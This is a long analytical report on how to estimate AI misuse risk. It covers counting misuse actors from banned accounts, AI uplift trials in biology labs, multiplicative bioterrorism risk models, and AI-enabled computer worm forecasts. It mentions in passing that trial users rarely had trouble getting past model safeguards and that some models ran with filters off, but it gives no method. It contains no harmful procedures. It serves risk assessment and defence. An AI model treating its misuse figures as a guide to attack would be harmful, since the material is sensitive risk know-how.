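Estimates of unseen actors are better when they count sightings that don't remove the actor. For *Invisible Offenders*, Roe-Sepowitz, Bontrager Ryon and colleagues placed decoy advertisements for prostitution in 15 US cities and analyzed the 677 phone numbers that responded. Someone who answered one advertisement could still answer another. An AI company could count how many times its filters flagged each actor before the ban. But it should count a burst of flags from one project as a single sighting, because the extra repeats would make the estimate too low.

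Unlinked accounts also raise the estimate, because one actor seen five times looks like five actors seen once. OpenAI (2025) linked several accounts used to develop malware to one Russian-speaking operator, but a company won't always find such links. Chao's formula is unsuitable for the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied because the study treats each account as a separate actor.

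With two lists, the same error hides matches. If A and B had 80 actors in common but recognized only 60, the correct estimate would be 1,500, not 2,000. False matches make the estimate too low. If 20 of the 60 matches were wrong, perhaps because unrelated people used the same reseller, the correct estimate would be 3,000. An analyst can check for both problems by repeating the calculation with stricter and looser matching rules. If the estimate changes a lot, the matching isn't good enough.

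### Shared leads and separate customers

AI companies also help each other find misuse actors. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* quotes OpenAI as saying that it bans accounts and, "where appropriate," shares what it has learned with partners. This sharing makes the two-list estimate too low. Suppose B found 20 of the 60 actors on both lists only because A had told it about them. Without those leads, B would have had 280 actors, 40 of them on both lists, and the estimate would have been 400 × 280 / 40 = 2,800.

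*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "precaptured" for people whom one agency refers to another. The second agency hasn't found them independently, so their presence on both lists doesn't help in estimating the total. In a simulated population of 200,000 with such referrals, a model that ignored the referrals gave an estimate of 154,400.

A third list lets an analyst model some of the links between lists, but the total may still be uncertain. Jones and colleagues also analyzed English records from drug treatment, arrests and probation, which named 192,551 problem drug users. Four models fitted the data perfectly and gave totals of 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000. Choosing among the models requires knowing how people got onto each list. AI companies could record how they found each actor and leave out those they found only through another company's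 lead.

Two lists can also overlap too little because the companies have different customers. If many actors use only A's models and many others use only B's, few will appear on both lists even if each company is good at catching its own, and the estimate will be too high. One sign of this is that the overlap varies greatly by language or country. Estimating each group separately and adding the results would reduce the error.

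### Actors whom no provider can see

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that providers' logs cover only the models they host. Even a perfect capture–recapture estimate from those logs would therefore leave out people who use only open-weight models on their own computers. It would undercount the total number of misuse actors, and the companies could not detect the error from their own data.

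Van der Heijden and colleagues faced a similar problem with people who keep an illegal gun buried at home and can never be caught with it. They argued that leaving these people out of the estimate matters little, because a gun hidden that well threatens nobody. That argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, because someone can run one in private and still use it to attack other people.

Investigations of break-ins reveal some of these actors and could give an analyst an additional list, but that list would leave out actors who never succeed and those who cause other kinds of harm.

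### Reporting a range

When the assumptions fail, an analyst can still report a range. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, developed a method that requires only limits on how strongly the lists depend on each other. One way to express this dependence is an odds ratio, which is the odds of being on B's list for actors who are on A's, divided by the same odds for actors who are not. A ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. Shared leads push it above 1, and separate customers push it below 1. For two lists:

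Unseen actors = odds ratio × (only on A × only on B) / on both

In the example, 340 actors are only on A's list and 240 are only on B's, so the number of unseen actors is 1,360 times the odds ratio.

| Assumed odds ratio | Unseen actors | Total actors | Share found by at least one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 680 | 1,320 | 48% |
| 1 | 1,360 | 2,000 | 32% |
| 2 | 2,720 | 3,360 | 19% |
| 5 | 6,800 | 7,440 | 9% |

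An analyst who is sure that the companies share leads, but unsure how many, might report a range from 2,000 actors, if the companies found 32% of them, to 7,440, if they found 9%. Readers who think 9% is too pessimistic can substitute their own figure. The analyst should widen the range to allow for chance and state that it excludes people who use only other models.

Without a usable overlap, the analyst has to assume a detection rate and divide the number of known actors by it. A company could roughly estimate the rate by having testers imitate different types of misuse actors and counting how many it catches. Real actors may be more careful than the testers, so the range of assumed rates should extend below the rate found in the test.

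*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) treats recorded cases of harm as a firm minimum and recommends giving no estimate if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. For misuse actors, the minimum is firm only after the analyst has removed duplicate accounts and false alarms. A company that has confirmed 500 separate actors, and believes it catches between 2% and 50% of the actors who misuse its models, should report a range of 1,000 to 25,000 and give both percentages.

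## Estimating skill, persistence and the help AI gives

Expected harm depends partly on how many misuse actors there are and how likely they are to succeed. That likelihood depends on their skill, their persistence and the help they get from AI. Most of the published evidence on these three things concerns biological weapons, which governments and AI companies treat as one of the most serious misuse risks.

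### How long would-be attackers keep trying

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates how persistent lone bioterrorists are, meaning individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organization. Righetti starts with people who intend to make a biological weapon and will spend at least a month on it.

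| Months of effort (t) | Share willing to spend at least that long | 90% range | 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – | 100% |
| 3 | 32% | 20% to 60% | 33% |
| 6 | 16% | 7% to 40% | 17% |
| 12 | 8% | 2% to 30% | 8% |
| 24 | 4% | 1% to 20% | 4% |

The central estimates almost exactly follow the curve 1/t, so each doubling of the time halves the number of people left:

Chance of lasting 2t months, for someone who has lasted t = (1/2t) / (1/t) = 1/2

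An actor who has lasted a month therefore has an even chance of lasting a second month, and one who has lasted a year has an even chance of lasting another year. The chance of quitting within the next month falls from one in two after the first month to one in 13 after a year. If people instead quit at a constant rate that left 32% at three months, only about 0.2% would be left after a year.

The curve could have this shape because impatient people leave early and stubborn ones remain, or because people become more committed as they invest more. If the first explanation is right, an analyst should model the impatient and the stubborn as separate types. Under either explanation, a single average would be misleading because it depends on where the curve ends. The average is about 4.2 months if everyone stops by two years and 5.8 months if the curve continues to ten years. Righetti ends the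 curve at two years because a science graduate who spent longer than that could have earned a PhD instead.

All three main sources behind the curve are weak. One is a set of case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes, in which a researcher used public reports to estimate how many months each plot took. The estimates suggest that about half of plotters last three months and 5% to 45% last a year. But plots usually become public because someone carried them out or the police found them. People who quietly gave up after six weeks are probably missing, which would make attackers look more persistent than they are.

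Another source is a dataset on how lone terrorists prepared. About half did something comparable to firearms training, and about a quarter something comparable to raising money. Righetti had to judge how much effort each activity represents, and nearly all the cases involved guns or explosives.

The third source is a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Their median estimates of the share of people who would last were about 35% at three months, 15% at six, 5% at twelve and 1% at 24. These are opinions, and they fall faster than 1/t. By these figures, someone who has lasted a year has only a one-in-five chance of lasting another, so the even chance that 1/t implies depends on giving the survey limited weight. Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, but only as a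 sanity check.

The curve measures time, not the number of failures an actor will accept. It also assumes that trained biologists and amateurs are equally persistent, although people who expect to succeed may well try for longer. Someone who gives up on biology may still try to cause harm. The cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological weapons, then made sarin. An analyst would need a different curve for fraudsters or extortion groups.

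Persistence matters so much because success takes time. The median survey respondent estimated that a science graduate trying to make a virus would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Righetti calculates that 63% of the successes would come from people who try for at least a year, though fewer than one in ten last that long. To raise the overall success rate much, an AI system would have to help the many people who now quit after three to six months.

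### Two trials with very different results

In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants an AI system and others only ordinary tools, then compare the results. Two trials published in February 2026 used AI models of the same mid-2025 generation, but AI made a large difference to novices in one trial and almost none in the other.

The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on written questions and computer tasks. (This is a different Zhang from the one who wrote the six-attribute taxonomy.) Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

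Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to about 17% with AI, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is higher because it is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

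The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. AI gave no advantage on one task, designing a virology experiment, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. This suggests that some of AI's value on the other tasks lay in finding the right information.

The second trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models with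 their safety filters turned off.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet but no AI (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

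This trial rules out less than its main result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The margin of error on the main result includes a success rate with AI of about 17%, which would be 2.6 times the internet group's rate and more than ten percentage points above it.

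The result surprised people who had studied the question. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and experts taken before the results came out. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

### Why written answers and laboratory results differ

Experts usually write test questions and include the technical details needed to answer them. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the steps by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells or good technique look like. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. The AI group became less convinced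 over the eight weeks that the models were helping them.

Much of this fits the idea that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, but bad advice from the models was also to blame. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial's records by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials for one task. Only 12 of them (21%) completed it, which seemed to show a lack of hands-on skill. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

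Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial may therefore understate how much current models would help. But the internet group did about as badly without AI advice to mislead it, so better advice would remove only one obstacle.

Researchers disagree about how much the others matter. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people confuse basic laboratory skills with expert judgment. They estimate that handling liquids and keeping samples sterile take days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest forms of biological misuse require only the basic skills. The trial partly supports their argument. Most participants learned to grow cells, which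 experts had expected to be hard, but very few completed the whole sequence in eight weeks.

UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announces a project to examine how well AI test scores track real laboratory capability. The project should provide more data on the gap between the two.

### Paid volunteers and real attackers

Neither trial recruited people who wanted to hurt anyone, so an analyst has to adjust the results. Some differences make the volunteers look more capable than attackers. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. On Righetti's curve, only about half of the would-be attackers who last one month would last two. The volunteers also worked openly in a stocked laboratory, while attackers must find their own equipment and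 avoid the police.

Other differences make volunteers look less capable. In the trial, they were not allowed to study at home or ask other people for help, and they had to do the tasks the researchers set. Attackers can work all night, recruit a friend or switch to an easier method. They may also care more about the result. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most of the people answering written questions were staff who earned the same hourly wage however well they did.

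Safeguards complicate the comparison too. About 90% of the AI users in that study gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. But they had permission to try and didn't risk losing their accounts, as real actors do. Some real actors would also stop at the first refusal.

Small trials are also unlikely to include exceptional people, who may be responsible for much of the harm. If one novice in 1,000 has the talent and patience to succeed with AI, a trial with 77 people in the AI group would have about a 7% chance of including one. This is another reason to give novices a range of success rates.

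### Who gains most from AI

The answer depends partly on how the analyst measures the gain. Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success at some task:

| Actor | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 3% | 2 |
| Middling | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| Expert | 95% | 98% | 3 |

The novice gains most in relative terms, because their chance of success triples. But expected harm depends on the gain in percentage points, which is largest for the middling actor. Who counts as middling depends on how hard the task is. An expert biologist might need little help from AI with a routine procedure but a lot with designing something new, a task a novice would fail with or without AI.

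Real AI systems don't triple everyone's odds, and the evidence on who benefits is patchy. In the laboratory trial, previous biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped people grow cells, but everyone in the trial was near the bottom of the skill scale. In cybercrime, forum research suggests that AI mainly helps skilled programmers.

In an early test of GPT-4, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to plan the steps of making a biological threat. Average accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies, describes the improvement as at most mild and not statistically significant. It also describes junior researchers who edited genes successfully with the help of an AI system called CRISPR-GPT. This demonstration included no controlled comparison,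 so it doesn't show how the researchers would have done without the system.

At the expert end of the skill range, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a standard cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. A model can therefore improve on established laboratory methods, which matters most to people who already know how to use them. But the 79-fold figure measures how much the procedure improved, not how much better scientists perform with AI than without it.

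Nobody seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial of how much AI helps skilled people. Anthropic has found that biologists with PhDs write better plans with its models than with the internet alone, but these were exercises on paper. The gap is serious because skilled people need less help to become dangerous, and a trial with undergraduates provides little evidence of how much AI would help them. AI companies are now worried about this group. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

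Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, explains the shortage in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success in original research is harder to define than success in an established procedure, and research with dangerous applications requires more oversight. Money is less of an obstacle, since the novice trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark cost. But trials are slow, and companies released four new frontier models while that one was running.

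There is less evidence outside biology. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) had only one participant, a novice undergraduate who used AI agents in hacking exercises.

The baseline for measuring uplift is also changing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used an AI model called Beam to plan how to make a dangerous virus, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model. This design measures what Beam adds to the AI tools people already have. If the two groups did equally well, releasing Beam might add little risk, but both models could still be giving novices far more help than the internet does. An analyst estimating the total effect of AI would still need a comparison with a group that had no AI.

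### Do people with the skill to do great harm want to?

A common reason for optimism is that people able to cause mass casualties seldom want to. This could mean that the desire is rare in every group, including the small group with the necessary skill. It could also mean that skilled people are less likely than others to want to do harm, perhaps because they have careers to lose or because years of training screen out dangerous people.

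The evidence supports the simpler version. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought the desire to start an epidemic was exceptionally rare. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bomb is easier to make than a biological weapon. An infectious disease may also kill their supporters.

There is less support for the idea that skilled people are less likely to intend harm. Righetti cites 13 cases in one database of people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. About half appeared to have STEM degrees, a much larger share than in the general population. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher. Experts and forecasters in Righetti's survey also thought biologists with laboratory PhDs were far more likely than other people to attempt a biological attack. Biologists know the option exists, and their better chance of success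 gives them more reason to try.

Righetti estimates that 0.3 in every million of these biologists would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million STEM graduates and 0.01 per million other people. The estimate for biologists could be ten times too high or too low. About 150,000 such biologists worldwide could afford the equipment, so the estimate implies one attempt roughly every 22 years.

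These rates are hard to check because failed and abandoned plots often go unreported. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. If attempts to make viruses are equally underreported, estimates of intent based on known plots are far too low.

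Uplift would make the intentions of less-trained people much more important. The table combines Righetti's estimates of ability and intent. The hypothetical AI scenario assumes, among other things, that AI enables another 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus in a laboratory. It also assumes that intent doubles among people without biology PhDs, which fits the idea that people are more likely to try something they expect to work. The last two columns, calculated here, assume that within each group the people able to make a virus are as likely to try as the rest.

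| Group | Number of people | Able to make a virus, now → with AI | Would try, per million per year, now → with AI | Able people who try, per century, now | Able people who try, per century, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.6 | 13.2 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

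In this scenario, the total rises from 1.7 to 19 per century, and the biologists' share falls from about half to less than a tenth. Many of these people would still fail outside a well-equipped laboratory or get caught, so the figures are not a forecast of attacks. Without the assumed doubling of intent, the total would be about 10.

Much of the protection today comes from the fact that few people are trained biologists and few of those intend harm. If millions of other people gained the same ability, safety would depend on how many of them intend harm, and estimates of that are at least as uncertain as those for biologists. The laboratory trial found no sign of a ten-point rise in success, but it was too small to exclude one, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

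## Calculating risk from a population

Estimates of how many actors there are, what they can do and what they want become an estimate of risk only when an analyst multiplies them together. Righetti's model of lone bioterrorists does this with six factors:

Expected deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The model builds on several earlier frameworks, including one that Sandberg and Nelson published in 2020.

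The first factor is the number of people who could afford the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, allowing for how soon most people give up. Operational success is the share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as police detection. Intent is the share who would try in a given year. Righetti puts the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people at 20%, and the average death toll of such an epidemic at 2.5 million.

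Each factor applies only to people who have passed the earlier ones. This matters most when estimating operational success. People who succeed at difficult laboratory work are probably unusually capable or determined, so Righetti gave them a higher rate of operational success than the evidence on ordinary terrorists suggests. An analyst who used the ordinary rate would underestimate the risk.

### Which group the risk comes from

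For biologists with laboratory PhDs, the central estimates give this annual chance of an epidemic:

150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million × 20% = 0.12%

The table repeats the calculation for all three groups, now and in Righetti's AI scenario. The results by group are this report's calculations from Righetti's inputs.

| Group | People able to carry out an attack, now → with AI | Annual chance of an epidemic, now → with AI | Share of the total risk, now → with AI |
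|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 20,000 → 40,000 | 0.12% → 0.24% | 70% → 18% |
| STEM graduates | 66,000 → 726,000 | 0.04% → 0.87% | 23% → 63% |
| Others | 66,000 → 660,000 | 0.01% → 0.26% | 8% → 19% |
| All | 152,000 → 1.4 million | 0.17% → 1.38% | 100% |

Fewer than one in a thousand people in the model are biologists with PhDs, but they account for about 70% of the risk today. With AI, STEM graduates account for most of the risk. A company would therefore miss most of the current risk if it worried only about novices, and most of the risk after the uplift if it worried only about experts.

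Righetti's simulation gives a rise in risk from 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). These totals are lower than the table's partly because the simulation draws each factor from a range and reports the middle result. The table's inputs come from Righetti's summary, which also differs from the detailed estimates. The summary puts operational success for people without PhDs at 33%, while Righetti's detailed table puts it at 26% and the accompanying text mentions 50%.

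The summary also labels the operational row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the main text makes clear that the row is a success rate. Anyone who took the label literally would put the PhDs' share of today's risk at 36% instead of 70%. The total would still be 0.17%, so checking only the total would not reveal the mistake.

The operational success rate stays the same in the AI scenario, even though the scenario assumes that AI can help people plan an attack. Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. Help with planning raises the rate, but AI also lowers it by getting less capable people through the laboratory stage, who are more likely to fail afterward. There is no direct evidence on the size of either effect.

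### The reviewers' lower figures

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic were 0.1% now (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI (0.1% to 3.3%). Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, compared with a rise from 2,000 to 14,000 in Righetti's version.

The experts disagreed with Righetti mainly about how many people AI would make capable. With AI, their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti's rose from 89,000 to 981,000. The experts also disagreed with each other more than the medians show, and on some factors individual experts' 90% ranges did not overlap.

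The similarity between the reviewers' medians and Righetti's estimates is weaker support than it appears, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning. People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Righetti acknowledges this and describes it as a drawback of giving reviewers enough information to judge the model.

### Finding the input that matters most

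A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. The simplest kind changes one input at a time. Applied to the central estimates, it gives:

| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.29% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.29% |
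| Intent doubles among people without biology PhDs | 0.23% |
| All four changes | 1.38% |

The success rate of STEM graduates has the largest effect. The four changes add 1.2 percentage points when made together, but their separate effects sum to only 0.69, so testing each input separately would miss over 40% of the increase. The combined effect is larger because the factors multiply. For example, doubling intent adds much more risk once ten times as many people can succeed.

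Righetti found the same pattern in the simulation. Raising STEM graduates' laboratory success to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their intent to one per million left them below 33,000. Making both changes raised expected deaths above 100,000 a year. An analyst should therefore test inputs together if one cause, such as a widely publicized AI system, could change both.

Another kind of sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs that cause most of the uncertainty, which may not be the ones that cause most of the increase. The table uses Righetti's 90% ranges for the chance that a biologist with a PhD carries out an attack in a given year, whether or not an epidemic follows.

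| Input | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of biologists | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 | 16% |
| Laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 10 | 16% |
| Operational success | 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 3% |
| Intent, per million per year | 0.03 to 3 | 100 | 65% |

Intent accounts for about two-thirds of the uncertainty in the estimate, even though it does not change for this group in the AI scenario. Knowing the exact number of biologists would barely narrow the estimate. More evidence on intent would help most, but Righetti expects intent to be the hardest factor to learn about, except perhaps for government agencies with private information.

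### Carrying uncertainty through

Multiplying all the low estimates together, and then all the high ones, produces far too wide a range for the result. For the four inputs above, the annual chance of attack would be between 0.0024% and 60%, a 25,000-fold range. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all four are at or below the bottom of their ranges is only 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

When independent factors multiply and each is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), their ranges combine like this:

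(log of the result's range)² = sum of (log of each input's range)²

"Range" here means the top divided by the bottom. Squaring the base-10 logarithm of each of the four inputs' ranges and adding the results gives 1² + 1² + 0.4² + 2² = 6.16. The square root is 2.48, which corresponds to a range of about 300-fold. Righetti's simulation gives 0.02% to 6%, also a 300-fold range. Each input's share in the table is its squared logarithm divided by 6.16.

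The same formula shows how far research could narrow the result's range. Knowing the exact number of biologists would narrow it from 300-fold to about 190-fold. Reducing the range for intent from 100-fold to 10-fold would instead narrow the result's range to about 60-fold.

A simulation can also estimate the range of results, without requiring each distribution to have a particular shape. The computer draws one value for each factor, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. But it still needs an assumption about whether the factors are related. If evidence that raised one estimate would also raise another, drawing their values independently makes the range too narrow.

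With ranges this wide, it matters which average a model reports. Righetti's simulation gives 2,000 deaths a year now (146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with AI (1,200 to 305,000). Righetti calls these expected deaths, but they are medians, so half of the simulated results are higher. Expected harm is a mean, and a few very high results can pull the mean far above the median. For a lognormal distribution:

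Mean / median = e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(top of 90% range / bottom) / 3.29

Here σ is about 1.7 in both scenarios, so the means are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year now and 58,000 with AI. AI still multiplies the risk by about seven, but the means are the right figures for comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it would save.

Even a mean does not describe a typical year, because no such epidemic would occur in almost any year, but one might kill millions in a rare year.

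### Computer worms and the number of attackers

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads between machines by itself. The NotPetya worm caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017 (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Their paper, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, models the risk of similar attacks, which destroy or encrypt data on many machines.

They argue that the main obstacle to such attacks is developing an "elite exploit", code that takes control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in two major worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. This suggests that other people were willing and able to do the rest of the work once they had the exploits.

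The model divides attackers into five classes, from about a million hobbyists to about five of the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies capability by willingness to get p, the chance of an attack within a year. It then combines the classes:

Expected damage from the first attack = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. Adding the five probabilities would count some years twice, because more than one class could attack in the same year. Halstead and Righetti consider only the first attack because it could prompt better security or inspire imitators.

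This formula accounts for the number of actors only through willingness, defined as the chance that at least one member of the class is willing to attack. If each member independently has a 1% chance of being willing, willingness is about 10% for a class of ten and 63% for a class of 100. Respondents had to account for the size of the class themselves. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate factor for the number of actors might have been better.

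The model also treats capability as the same for everyone in a class, so its estimate can be much too low for a large class with varied skills. Suppose 20 professional hackers are willing to release a worm, and AI makes each of them capable with an independent probability of 25%. Multiplying capability by willingness gives a 25% chance of an attack, but the chance that at least one of the 20 is capable is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%.

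Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in two rounds, with 21 respondents in the first and 17 in the second. They asked respondents to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. Under the risk model, this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage from the first major worm. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, they put the increase at about three- to fivefold.

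Respondents received background material without the researchers' own estimates, so anchoring is less of a concern than in the bioterrorism review. They broadly agreed on the total risk but disagreed about how willing states are to attack and how capable mid-level actors are. Agreement on a total means less when people disagree about its parts, because a high estimate of one factor can offset a low estimate of another. The risk model also used the researchers' own damage figure for every respondent, which brought the totals closer together.

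### Comparing the worm forecasts with 2026

The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026 and asked about damage in 2026. That year's events do not test the forecasts, because they matched neither scenario. The baseline assumed that AI would stop improving, but Halstead and Righetti report that AI models became dramatically better at developing exploits in 2026, with the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The other scenario assumed by default that anyone could download a model with this ability and no safeguards. When Halstead and Righetti wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards.

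Two news articles from 2026 described what AI worms could do, but neither is evidence of how much damage worms did. In June, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, 2026) reported on a prototype that researchers had built to help the world prepare. In October, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (eNCA, 2026) reported that Anthropic had warned of AI-powered worms soon spreading across smart gadgets. A worm that learns as it spreads may fall outside the risk model, which covers only worms that cannot rewrite their own code after release.

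Even a year that matched a scenario exactly would be a weak test. Suppose one forecaster gives a major worm a 5% chance in a year and another gives it 15%. A year without one is 95% likely if the first forecaster is right and 85% likely if the second is. Such a year should raise the odds in favor of the first forecaster by only about 12%, and it would take about six of them to double those odds.

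The survey's forecasts of AI progress are easier to judge. The median expert expected AI to reach the elite exploit threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would already reach the threshold if it were freely downloadable without safeguards. An analyst using the risk model today should give the high-capability scenario much more weight than the respondents did.

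### Attack steps and expert estimates

Murray and colleagues model cyberattacks in more detail. They divide each attack into steps based on the tactics in the ATT&CK catalog. For each step, they estimate the probability of success given that the attacker completed the previous step, then multiply these probabilities.

Because these chances multiply, AI that helps with every step increases an actor's chance of success far more than AI that helps with one. An actor with a 60% chance at each of five steps completes the attack 8% of the time. If AI raised that to 75% at each step, the overall chance would triple to 24%. The same increase at only one step would raise it to 10%.

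The researchers also needed to know how much AI changes each factor. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, they ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. The experts estimated each factor for AI systems of different abilities, measured by the hardest hacking task each system could complete in a standard test. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

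This required 50 sets of estimates from each expert for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues got the estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five cybersecurity experts. A human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, simulated and human experts gave similar probability estimates, with an average difference of no more than 6%. But the simulated experts often gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of actors and the damage per attack, on which the human experts also disagreed most with each other. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times higher.

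The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The comparison also weakens Murray and colleagues' finding that AI does not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. That finding compares scenarios for different types of attacker, and nearly all of those scenarios rely on a language model's guesses.

Some of the human answers were also questionable. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same estimates for every level of AI ability. With only nine experts, a single misunderstanding can noticeably change an average, so researchers should check unusual answers before combining them.

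To combine the estimates, the simulation picks an expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the factors. It then repeats this with another randomly chosen expert. Drawing all the factors from one expert preserves any correlation between that expert's answers. For example, an expert who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect each of them to do more damage. Drawing each factor from a different expert would lose that correlation and make extreme totals too rare.

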